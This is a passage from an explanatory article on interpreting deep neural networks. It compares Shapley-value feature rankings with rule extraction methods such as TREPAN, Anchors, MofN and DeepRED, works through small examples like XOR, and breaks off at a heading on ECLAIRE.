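# Explaining deep networks with extracted rules and neuron activations

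## What does a ranking of input features leave out?

A deep neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a set of blood measurements, into an output, such as a label. Training sets the values of thousands to billions of numerical parameters, and reading them one by one reveals almost nothing about why the network gave a particular answer. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, date the first attempts to explain such networks to the late 1980s.

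Feature rankings are a popular kind of explanation. An input feature is one measured quantity given to the network, such as a pixel, a word or a gene's expression level. A feature ranking orders these by a score for how much each affected one prediction, or the predictions overall. It identifies the inputs that mattered but leaves out how the network combined them. Two other approaches examine how the network combines inputs. Rule extraction restates a network's behaviour as IF-THEN conditions, and activation analysis studies what the network's internal units respond to and what they cause.

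### Neurons, layers and activations

The building block of a network is the neuron, a unit that takes in several numbers and outputs one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function *g*:

$$a = g(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation for that input. A common choice of *g* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The first layer holds the input features and the last holds the outputs. Grosse explains in the lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons* that the layers in between are called "hidden" because nobody knows ahead of time what their units should compute, so the network has to learn it during training. A deep network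 has many hidden layers.

A classifier typically outputs one number per class and picks the class with the largest number. During training, an algorithm compares the outputs with the correct labels on many examples and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function from inputs to outputs. Grosse's running example classifies handwritten digits into ten classes from 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image. Many of the neurons in its first hidden layer learn to respond to an edge at a certain angle in a certain place, without being programmed to do so.

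Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers collapses into a single weighted sum, and no thresholded weighted sum can compute even XOR ("exclusive or"), the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, is 1. Grosse builds a network for XOR by hand. One hidden neuron, *h₁*, switches on if at least one input is 1, and another, *h₂*, switches on only if both are. The output neuron switches on when *h₁* is on and *h₂* is off. For example, *h₁* can switch on when *x₁* + *x₂* exceeds 0.5, *h₂* when the same sum exceeds 1.5, and the output when *h₁* − *h₂* exceeds 0.5.

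### Shapley values

Many feature rankings are based on the Shapley value, which game theorists have used since the 1950s to divide a payout among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the same approach to give each input feature a share of a particular prediction.

The calculation needs a number for what the network outputs when only some of the inputs are known. Call the set of known inputs *S*. The usual recipe keeps the inputs in *S* at their actual values, draws all the others at random from the data, and averages the network's output over the draws. That average is *v*(*S*). The contribution of input *i*, given *S*, is the change in the average when *i* becomes known too. The Shapley value is a weighted mean of these changes over every set *S* that lacks *i*, where *d* is the number of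 inputs and |*S*| the number of inputs in *S*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights correspond to revealing the inputs one at a time in random order, and *φᵢ* is the expected change in the average output when input *i* is revealed.

This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) list in *shapiq*, a software package for such scores: when functions are added, their scores add too; an input with no effect gets zero; inputs that contribute equally get equal scores; and the scores add up to the whole payout (here, the gap between this prediction and the average one). Computing the scores exactly means evaluating every set of inputs. The number of sets doubles with each added input, reaching 65,536 for 16 inputs, so most software estimates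 the scores by sampling when there are more inputs.

A Shapley value describes a single prediction. Practitioners rank inputs for a whole model by averaging the absolute value of *φᵢ* over many data points. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found that this practice is spreading through the sciences without a theoretical guarantee.

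### Three functions with one ranking

Take two inputs, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, independent of each other. Let the network compute AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and explain its prediction for the input (1, 1). With nothing known, the average output is 1/4. With either input known to be 1, it is 1/2. With both known, it is 1. If *x₁* comes first, its jump is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4; if it comes after *x₂*, its jump is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The mean of the two is 3/8, the Shapley value of *x₁*. The same steps for the other inputs, and for OR and XOR, fill a small table of Shapley values for *x₁*:

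| Input (*x₁*, *x₂*) | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/8 | −3/8 | −1/4 |
| (0, 1) | −3/8 | −1/8 | +1/4 |
| (1, 0) | +1/8 | +3/8 | +1/4 |
| (1, 1) | +3/8 | +1/8 | −1/4 |
| Mean absolute value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three functions treat the two inputs alike, so *x₂* has the same mean. The ranking is therefore a tie at exactly 0.25 in every case, and nobody who sees only the ranking can work out which function the network computes. Short rules separate them at once:

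- AND: IF *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 1 THEN 1, ELSE 0.
- OR: IF *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 0 THEN 0, ELSE 1.
- XOR: IF *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 0 THEN 1; IF *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 1 THEN 1; ELSE 0.

Before averaging, the signed Shapley values in the table differ from column to column, and adding both inputs' scores to the average output recovers every output exactly. A defender of Shapley values can therefore fairly blame the averaging for the lost information. But the scores for every possible input are equivalent to the function's full truth table, which is too large to read for 784 pixels. People normally get scores for a single prediction, and these stay ambiguous. Under XOR, both inputs score −1/4 at (0, 0) and again at (1, 1), although the output is 0 for different reasons. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found the same ambiguity with Integrated Gradients, a scoring method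 that adds up the network's gradient along a path from a baseline input. It gave the two cases identical scores on a neural network for XOR.

The problem also arises with inputs that aren't binary. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function *x₁* + 2*x₂x₃* at the point (1, 1, 1), with independent inputs that average zero. Each input gets a Shapley value of 1, even though *x₁* acts alone and *x₂* and *x₃* act only through their product. At that point, a small change in *x₂* or *x₃* moves the output twice as far as the same change in *x₁*.

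### What rules and activations could add

A ranking of input features leaves out combinations of conditions, exceptions and thresholds. It can't show that AND requires both inputs to be 1, or that XOR is OR except when both inputs are 1. For an example with a threshold, suppose a network outputs 1 when its single input, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, exceeds *t*. The input's mean absolute Shapley value is 2*t*(1 − *t*), which is 0.42 whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.7. IF-THEN rules can express combinations, exceptions and thresholds, so rule extraction can in principle supply all three.

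Rules about inputs and outputs don't show which intermediate quantities a network computes or in what order. Grosse's XOR network detects "at least one" and "both", then subtracts the second from the first. A different network could detect "*x₁* without *x₂*" and "*x₂* without *x₁*", then output 1 if either is on. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same Shapley values and input-output rules. Only their hidden activations distinguish them. Intervening on those activations also shows how each neuron affects the output. For example, Grosse's network computes OR when *h₂* is held at zero, because it no longer subtracts anything when both inputs are on. Rules can also describe hidden activations by including neurons in their conditions (IF *h₁* is on and *h₂* is off THEN 1), and researchers have extracted such rules from trained XOR networks.

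A rule for one prediction can also be a sufficient condition: a minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use this idea to argue against Shapley values. They count an input as relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one such set, and they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs. In 61.72% of the functions, some prediction had an irrelevant input with a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. Their main example amounts to a function that outputs 1 when *x₁* is 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0, and the zeros in *x₂*, *x₃* and *x₄* guarantee it. Here *x₁* is irrelevant but has the largest Shapley value, 0.17 against −0.12 for each of the others.

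Marques-Silva and Huang go too far in concluding that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for this purpose. By their own counts, the misordering occurs in about one prediction in ten, and an irrelevant input ranks first in fewer than two in a thousand. The score for *x₁* also reflects a real effect. When nothing else is known, learning that *x₁* is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, and Shapley values include such effects in their average. The example does establish the narrower point that a high score is no evidence that an input helped to guarantee the prediction.

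### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

A rule set or decision tree that imitates a network is called a surrogate, and it is judged on several properties, including fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the network. Accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct label. Suppose the correct labels follow OR, the network has wrongly learned XOR, and the surrogate is the rule for OR. The surrogate's accuracy is 100%, but its fidelity is 75% because it differs from the network when both inputs are 1. This is the only case the network gets wrong, so the surrogate hides the network's error.

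Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand and use the explanation. Ras and colleagues call this interpretability and divide it into clarity (the explanation is unambiguous) and parsimony (it is simple). They add that how simple an explanation should be depends partly on the user, and they rate rule extraction as arguably the most interpretable family of methods. However, Stan's *Symbols and Neurons* reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation from January 2017 to June 2025 and found few with human subjects, although rule sets and decision trees dominate.

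Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction or the inputs close to it, or global, covering the network's behaviour on all inputs. The Shapley values of one data point are local, while the ranking of features by mean absolute Shapley value is global. Ras and colleagues consider local explanations more faithful. This makes sense for rules, since a rule for one neighbourhood has to match far less of the network's behaviour.

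"Compositional" has two meanings in this literature. It can describe an input built from parts, such as a sentence, whose meaning depends on how its words are arranged. In statistics, compositional data are measurements that are shares of a fixed total, such as the relative abundances of gut bacteria that biologists rank as markers of disease.

### What rankings do well, and scores for pairs

Rankings of input features work on any model and fit on one page, and for some functions they leave out little. For example, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, local Shapley values recover each of those functions up to a constant.

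A ranking can also show which inputs to ignore, if the analyst computes it properly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example in which the data lie on a ring and the function depends on an input whose Shapley value is zero at every data point. This can happen because the calculation mixes values from different data points and so evaluates the function off the ring, where its values can be chosen to cancel the input's effect. They fix this by shuffling each column of the data independently and computing the scores on the shuffled data. They prove that if an input's score is zero across all points that such shuffling can produce, the function does not depend on that input on those points, and that a small average score limits the harm from dropping it.

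Scoring pairs of inputs recovers some of what a ranking loses. In the two-input example, the pair score is *v*({1, 2}) − *v*({1}) − *v*({2}) + *v*(∅), which is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. Its mean absolute value is 0.5 under XOR and 0.25 under both AND and OR, so a ranking of pairs distinguishes XOR from the other two but not AND from OR. The sign of the score does distinguish them. At (1, 1) the pair scores +1/4 under AND, where both inputs are necessary, and −1/4 under OR, where either would have been enough. Muschalik and colleagues call the positive case synergy and the negative case redundancy.

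Pair scores help with language too. Janizek and colleagues compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". The first correctly classed it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the second classed it as negative with 97.6%. In the first, "not" and "bad" had a positive joint score. The second had mostly picked up negative pairs, such as "movie" with "bad".

Larger groups of inputs soon become impractical to list, since one hundred words contain about 75 million groups of five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them. The method blanks out random subsets of an input, records the language model's output each time, fits decision trees to the results, and takes the important groups from the trees. Across four datasets, the resulting scores reconstructed the model's outputs 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per input. The improvement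 over SHAP would be larger, since earlier work on much the same data found SHAP less faithful than that linear model. But matching the full fitted model took around 200 terms for a single prediction, which is a lot to read, and none of those terms represents an intermediate step in the language model's computation.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) shows that a large family of scores has a weakness similar to the one in the AND, OR and XOR example. Its theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if its scores for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of its scores for each function. The theorems assume continuous inputs, so they don't cover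 the binary example, which only illustrates the weakness. They also assume a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Under these conditions, a procedure that uses only the scores can do no better than random guessing on questions about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether the output would change if one feature moved a little. Intuitively, completeness ties the scores to the total change from the baseline, but a flexible function can reach the same total whether it is steep or flat near the input. The theorems concern what the scores can guarantee when nothing else is known about the model, and do not show that scores mislead on every trained network.

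*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines when that guarantee holds again. It considers all the functions that a user thinks possible and that match the observed prediction, and defines an explanation as informative if learning it narrows what those functions could predict on a random sample of other inputs. SHAP fails even this weak requirement for decision trees of unlimited depth. The Shapley values at a point depend only on the function's overall average and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with that point. A deep enough tree can therefore make any predictions on a finite sample of points that share no coordinate with it, while keeping the same Shapley values. SHAP becomes informative when the trees' depth is limited.

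Günther and colleagues prove the same for anchors, which are local rules of the form "inputs in this box mostly get the same label". With unlimited depth, a rule that holds for 95% of its box places no constraint on the labels of any finite sample. A rule that holds without exception does constrain them, because it fixes the label throughout a region. The difference between 95% and 100% therefore matters more than it appears to when someone extracts rules from a network complex enough to need explaining.

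Correlated inputs can also make a ranking unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a lender whose data include income and the ratio of debt to income. A model retrained with a new random seed may switch from relying mainly on one of these variables to relying mainly on the other, while predicting about as well. A ranking faithful to each model would then change order, so if ties are forbidden, no ranking can be both faithful and stable across retraining. The paper reports such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models nearly removes the changes in order, but the resulting ranking includes ties. Stability across retraining matters little for explaining one particular network, but an unstable ranking should not be presented as a fact about borrowers. Rules extracted from the two models would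 presumably differ in the same way.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a concrete question and testing it directly on the model. For example, to learn whether a higher income would reverse a loan refusal, a user can raise the income in the input and run the network again. They find that repeated evaluation of this kind can outperform more elaborate attribution methods. It needs no access to the network's weights, and each run adds an input-output pair to the data from which a learning algorithm could fit a rule.

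## How can rules be learned from a network's inputs and outputs alone?

Black-box extraction runs a network on many inputs and fits a surrogate, usually a decision tree or a short list of rules, to the outputs. It does not use the network's weights or activations.

### The 1995 taxonomy

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle surveyed rule extraction in 1995 and sorted the methods by five criteria. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, list them as the form of the rules, how far the method looks inside the network, whether it needs a special architecture or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and the computing cost. Later surveys mostly sort methods by how far they look inside the network:

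| Term from 1995 | Plain name | What the method uses |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | Black-box extraction | The network's inputs and outputs |
| Decompositional | Layer-based extraction | Weights or activations, to build rules for each neuron and then join them |
| Eclectic | Hybrid | Knowledge of the network's internals, to help a program learn input-output rules |

Pedagogical methods use the network as a teacher that labels examples for a second learner. Ras and colleagues trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, which treated rule extraction as an ordinary learning task whose target is the function the network computes.

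El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from feedforward networks, in which each layer feeds only later ones. The earliest paper dates from 1988, and many more appeared in the 1990s. Interest then declined until work on interpretability recently revived. Most of the methods suit networks with few hidden layers.

### TREPAN

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an input. Each internal node is a question, each branch is an answer, and each leaf is a label. Every path from the top to a leaf is an IF-THEN rule, and every possible input follows exactly one path.

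Standard algorithms such as C4.5 and CART grow a tree from a fixed set of labelled examples. Each split divides the examples, so the questions near the bottom rest on very few of them. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), avoid this problem by having the network label as many new inputs as the tree needs. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

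1. Run the network on its training examples and replace the correct labels with the network's outputs.
2. Start with a single leaf. At each later step, split the leaf with the highest score, which is the share of inputs that reach it times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that 10% of inputs reach, with disagreement on half of them, scores 0.05. It goes ahead of a leaf that 40% reach, with disagreement on a tenth (0.04).
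3. Count the training examples at the chosen leaf. If there are fewer than a set minimum, make up the difference with synthetic inputs that meet every condition on the path to that leaf, and label them with the network. With a minimum of 1,000, as in the original experiments, a leaf with 60 examples gets 940 synthetic ones.
4. Choose the question that best separates the labels, then try to improve it by adding conditions.
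5. Stop splitting a branch when its inputs almost certainly share one label, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

The questions can take the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold". For example, "at least 2 of *a*, not-*b* and *c*" replaces three separate rules with two conditions each. TREPAN stops splitting when enough inputs in a row have the same label. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) derives the number needed as *z*²(1 − *ε*)/*ε*, where *ε* is the tolerated share of exceptions and *z* depends on the confidence required. To be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 5%, TREPAN needs 52 identically labelled inputs in a row.

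The original results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 neurons. On data from 303 heart patients with 13 measurements each, TREPAN's trees averaged 11.8 internal nodes and matched the networks' predictions for 94.1% of held-out patients. They were 81.8% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the networks and 71.0% for C4.5 trees grown from the correct labels. The C4.5 trees were also larger, averaging 17.5 internal nodes, but the size comparison favored TREPAN because Craven and Shavlik capped its trees at 15.

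Fidelity was lowest, at 85.7%, for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The trees' accuracy was 87.6%, so they matched the correct labels more often than they matched the networks. Craven attributes the low fidelity to the networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 inputs, which a small tree can't reproduce.

Fidelity also counts every disagreement equally. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that other researchers had trained to control lifts. The extracted tree had only four internal nodes but chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time. The disagreements clustered where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally, so agreement was higher where it rated one action clearly above the other.

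### Why greedy trees fail on XOR

TREPAN, C4.5 and CART are greedy: they choose the question that looks best now, without checking what it would make possible later. C4.5 and TREPAN judge questions by information gain or a close variant of it. This is the drop in entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If a share *p* of the labels are 1, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

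Entropy is 0 when all labels agree and 1 when they are evenly divided. The gain from a question is the entropy before the split minus the weighted average entropy of the branches, where each branch's weight is its share of the inputs.

If a network computes XOR on two independent binary inputs, each 1 half the time, its output is also 1 half the time and has an entropy of 1. Splitting on *x₁* leaves two branches. In each branch, the output is 0 or 1 depending on *x₂*, so the entropy is still 1 and the gain is 1 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0. Splitting on *x₂* also gains nothing. For AND, the entropy starts at *H*(¼) = 0.811 and a split on *x₁* leaves an average of 0.5, a gain of 0.311.

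An algorithm that splits only when it gains information will stop immediately on XOR, because neither input is informative alone, and return a single leaf with 50% fidelity. If it split on *x₁* anyway, splitting each branch on *x₂* would gain a full bit and complete a perfect tree. An algorithm that splits without requiring a gain has to choose its first input at random. This is harmless with two inputs, but if the network also receives 20 irrelevant binary inputs, the first choice is relevant only 2 times in 22.

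The same problem affects parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, all splits look equally good on parity, and learning it takes 2ⁿ examples for *n* inputs. Drawing more synthetic points doesn't help a greedy tree choose its first split, because every option has a true gain of zero and more points only make the estimate of that gain more precise.

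TREPAN's compound questions help somewhat. On XOR, the question "are *x₁* and *x₂* both 1?" has a gain of 0.311 because it isolates one of the two cases in which the output is 0. Craven reports that short-sightedness did not seem to be a problem for TREPAN in practice, and suggests these questions as a reason. But TREPAN builds them by extending the best single-input question, and on XOR with many irrelevant inputs, that question is usually about an irrelevant input.

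Unbalanced data also help. If each input is 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, splitting on *x₁* gains about 0.028 bits, which is detectable in a large sample. Real data are rarely balanced exactly, but imbalance does not guarantee that greedy algorithms will find a shallow, accurate tree. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) proves this for input probabilities with small random changes, which remove any exact balance. The paper constructs functions that a tree of depth *k* computes perfectly, but for which greedy algorithms build trees of depth exponential in *k* before they reach high accuracy.

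The greedy search causes this failure, and black-box access allows better searches. Flipping *x₁* while holding the other inputs fixed always changes the output of XOR, so a few runs of the network are enough to show that *x₁* matters. Craven discusses an algorithm by Nader Bshouty that uses such queries to learn any decision tree on binary inputs, in time polynomial in the size of the smallest tree that represents the function exactly. However, the algorithm outputs a logical circuit instead of a tree, and for a trained network the smallest exact tree may be enormous.

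### How synthetic points shape the rules

TREPAN draws each input feature from its own distribution in the training data, independently of the others. If a data set records age and years of employment, it can create a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The training data contain no such person, so training never checked the network's answer for one. The tree may still use some of its few splits to describe that answer.

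Craven measured the effect by changing the source of the points in six tasks and testing fidelity on real held-out data. When TREPAN drew points uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs, fidelity was considerably worse in three tasks. Using no synthetic points also made fidelity clearly worse in three tasks, including the heart task, where real examples were scarce, but made little difference in a task with 20,000 examples.

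In the sixth task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, dropping the synthetic points raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven explains that the inputs in this task depend on each other in many known ways, so drawing them independently produced misleading examples. TREPAN re-estimates the distributions further down the tree, which should capture some of these dependencies, but this barely changed fidelity in any of the six tasks.

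Real data are a good remedy where they exist. Because the network supplies the labels, unlabelled examples work as well as labelled ones. Craven notes that unlabelled examples are plentiful in fields such as molecular biology. A simulator can also generate realistic inputs.

However, realistic points can hide a rule's mistakes. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data and the network uses only the first. A rule that uses the second instead can still have 100% fidelity on real data, and the mistake will show up only on unrealistic points where the two inputs differ. Realistic points therefore suit someone who wants to predict the network's outputs in normal use, but an analyst who wants to find out which inputs the network relies on, or what it would do in unfamiliar conditions, needs some points that break the usual patterns. A fidelity figure means little without a description of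 the points used to measure it.

### Rules for a single prediction

Other black-box methods look for local rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions that hold for the input in question and are almost enough to fix the output. Let *f* be the network, *x* the input, *A* the conditions, and *z* a random variation of *x*. A rule has two key properties:

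$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z)=f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P(z \text{ satisfies } A)$$

A rule's precision is how reliably it predicts the network's output when it applies, and its coverage is how often it applies. In the original experiments, a rule needed a precision of at least 95% to count as an anchor. The algorithm selects the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds.

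For example, a network could take six independent binary inputs, each 1 half the time, and output 1 when *x₁* is 1 and at least one of the other five is 1. The prediction to explain is its output of 1 when all six inputs are 1.

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 100% |
| *x₂* = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| *x₁* = 1 | 96.9% | 50% |
| *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 1 | 100% | 25% |

The anchor is "IF *x₁* = 1 THEN 1". It fails only when the other five inputs are all 0, in one of 32 cases. The rule with both conditions has no exceptions but applies half as often. A user who sees only the anchor would not learn that at least one other input must also be 1.

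The search starts with no conditions and adds one at a time. For each candidate rule, it samples variations of the input that satisfy the rule and runs the network on them. A statistical procedure directs most of the sampling to candidates whose ranking is still in doubt. The algorithm keeps the ten most precise candidates, extends each with another condition, and repeats. Keeping ten candidates makes the search less likely to miss a good rule than keeping one, but it can still fail on XOR. If the network computes XOR on two of 100 binary inputs, every one-condition rule has a precision of 50%. Ten rules chosen at random would include at least one of the two relevant inputs only about a fifth of the time.

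Ribeiro and colleagues also applied Anchors to text, replacing words in a sentence with similar ones of the same part of speech. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor for a positive prediction was the presence of both "not" and "bad".

Most anchors apply to few inputs. For a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, anchors had an average precision of 95.6% on held-out people and an average coverage of 7.6%. For a network that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, average precision was 93.4% and average coverage was 1.1%. That precision is below the 95% threshold because the algorithm enforces the threshold on its own sampled variations, not on new people. Choosing anchors that complement each other raises coverage. For a different model of the same re-arrest data, ten such rules together covered about half of the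 cases, while a single rule covered 4.8% on average.

Anchors also become long near a decision boundary, where almost any change reverses the output. Ribeiro and colleagues show an anchor with conditions on nine of the twelve recorded facts about a person, for a prediction that the model made with a probability of only 57%. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method must divide continuous inputs into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that the sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

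Guidotti and colleagues introduced LORE in 2018. It uses a genetic algorithm to generate inputs close to the one being explained, some with the same output and some with a different one, and fits a small decision tree to them. The tree provides a rule for the prediction and changes to the input that would reverse it.

### Reach, cost and a recent application

Black-box extraction works on almost any model. TREPAN, for example, needs only a fixed list of input values and an output that falls into categories, and Craven applied it to groups of 20 voting networks in the telephone task. Black-box extraction is also the only kind of rule extraction available to someone who can query a model but can't see its weights.

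The method needs only a modest amount of data and computing time. With a minimum of 1,000 points per split and at most 15 splits, choosing the questions takes no more than about 15,000 labelled points, plus some for deciding when to stop. Craven shows that the computing time for each split grows polynomially with the number of points and inputs, and that the network's size affects it only through the time the network takes to run.

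Alsowail, Ho and Mackie used the approach on two medical data sets in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026). They fitted CART trees to the outputs of trained networks, converted the trees into rules, and looked for a smaller set of rules that worked as well. One of their selection methods ranks the rules by their effect on the predictions, using Shapley values computed for the rules instead of the inputs.

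| Data set | Network's accuracy | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

These rule sets are compact and lose little accuracy. It is less clear how well they describe the networks, because Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but report only accuracy. With two classes, the rules and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so their accuracies limit the possible range of fidelity. For breast cancer, the network is wrong on 6% of cases and the four rules on 8%, so fidelity lies between 86% and 98%. For diabetes, the error rates are 23% and 27%, so fidelity lies between 50% and 96%. The eight diabetes rules might closely copy the network, or they might be a different classifier with similar accuracy.

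Craven also suggests applying TREPAN to part of a network. An analyst can treat one hidden neuron's activation as the output, divide it into "high" and "low", and grow a tree that predicts the category from the inputs. The learning procedure stays the same, but it now requires access to the network's internals.

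## How can rules be built from the hidden layers?

Layer-based extraction describes neurons or layers with rules, then combines these into rules that link the inputs to the output. Early methods worked from the weights, while later ones mostly use the network's activations on its training data.

### One neuron as an M-of-N rule

A neuron with three binary inputs, a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1.5 computes the sum *x₁* + *x₂* + *x₃* − 1.5. The sum is positive when at least two inputs are 1. If the neuron switches on for positive sums and stays off otherwise, it is equivalent to the rule "at least 2 of *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃*".

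This is an M-of-N rule ("at least M of these N conditions hold"), the form that TREPAN uses for its compound questions. It is an AND when M equals N and an OR when M is 1. Between these extremes, the format is much more compact than separate AND rules, of which 5-of-10 would take 252. A negative weight puts a NOT in front of its condition.

The direct way to extract rules from a neuron is to search for sets of inputs that switch it on whatever the other inputs are, and to turn each minimal set into a rule. But the number of possible sets doubles with every added input. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, ran a limited search of this kind on networks for two molecular biology tasks and still got about 300 rules per task. They found that many of these were fragments of M-of-N rules. In their example, four separate rules for one neuron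 amount to "at least 3 of *B*, *C*, *D* and not-*E*".

Their own algorithm, MofN, looks for this structure directly. Suppose a neuron has four binary inputs with weights 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1, and a bias of −3:

1. Group the weights that are close together. The first three form a group and 0.1 stays alone.
2. Set every weight in a group to the group's average, here 2.0.
3. Remove groups that make no difference. The first three inputs contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6, and adding 0.1 never carries the total past 3.
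4. Retrain the biases with the weights fixed, since the earlier steps can change when a neuron switches on. Assume that the bias stays at −3.
5. Write the neuron as a rule: it is on if 2.0 times the number of true conditions exceeds 3.
6. Simplify the rule to "at least 2 of the first 3 inputs".

Towell and Shavlik designed the MofN algorithm for networks made with KBANN, their earlier system for turning an expert's rough rules into a network. KBANN creates a neuron for each conclusion in the rules and puts heavy weights on the conditions that lead to it. It also adds other connections with light weights, so that training on labelled examples can bring in conditions the expert missed. After training, MofN extracts the corrected rules. Towell and Shavlik found that these rules came close to the network's accuracy and did at least as well as rules from methods that edit the expert's rules directly.

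The algorithm assumes that every neuron is almost fully on or fully off, and that training does not change what a neuron stands for. The second assumption is plausible for KBANN because its neurons start out with names, whereas neurons in an ordinary network start with only random weights. El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that layer-based methods often treat each hidden neuron as one meaningful concept, although networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. ReLU activations also have no upper limit, so "on" can cover very different values.

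*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) extends M-of-N rules to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It extracts the rules layer by layer and defines measures of their accuracy and complexity.

### DeepRED and REM-D

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), dropped the assumption that neurons are either on or off. Their algorithm learns thresholds on the activations instead. It extends an earlier method for networks with one hidden layer, and handles each output class as follows:

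1. Run the training examples through the network and record every activation.
2. Grow a decision tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer. Its paths give rules such as "IF *h₂* > 0.5 and *h₁* ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1".
3. For each separate condition, such as *h₂* > 0.5, grow another tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat this for each earlier layer until the conditions refer to the network's inputs.
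5. Replace each condition with the rules found for it, one layer at a time, and delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

Grosse's XOR network shows why this can work where a greedy tree fails. The network outputs 1 when *h₁* ("at least one input is 1") is on and *h₂* ("both are 1") is off. A tree for "*h₁* is on" has two successful paths: *x₁* = 1, or *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 1. A tree for "*h₂* is off" also has two: *x₁* = 0, or *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 0. Pairing each path from the first tree with each from the second gives four rules. Two of them require *x₁* to be both 0 and 1, so DeepRED deletes them. The other two simplify to the correct rules for XOR. This works because the hidden layer splits XOR into "at least one" and "both", which a greedy tree can easily learn.

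The same pairing makes the number of rules grow rapidly. Suppose a rule has two conditions, and each condition has three replacement rules with two conditions each. One round of replacement turns the rule into 3² = 9 rules with four conditions each. A second round turns each of those into 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 729 with eight conditions each. A third round produces 4,782,969 rules. Deleting contradictions and duplicates helps, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially.

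REM-D, a later version of DeepRED, grows its trees with C5.0 instead of its predecessor, C4.5. It also saves memory by replacing conditions as soon as it has rules for them. But it combines the replacements in the same way, so its worst-case running time is also exponential. In both methods, each tree imitates conditions that an earlier tree only approximated, so the approximations accumulate.

### ECLAIRE

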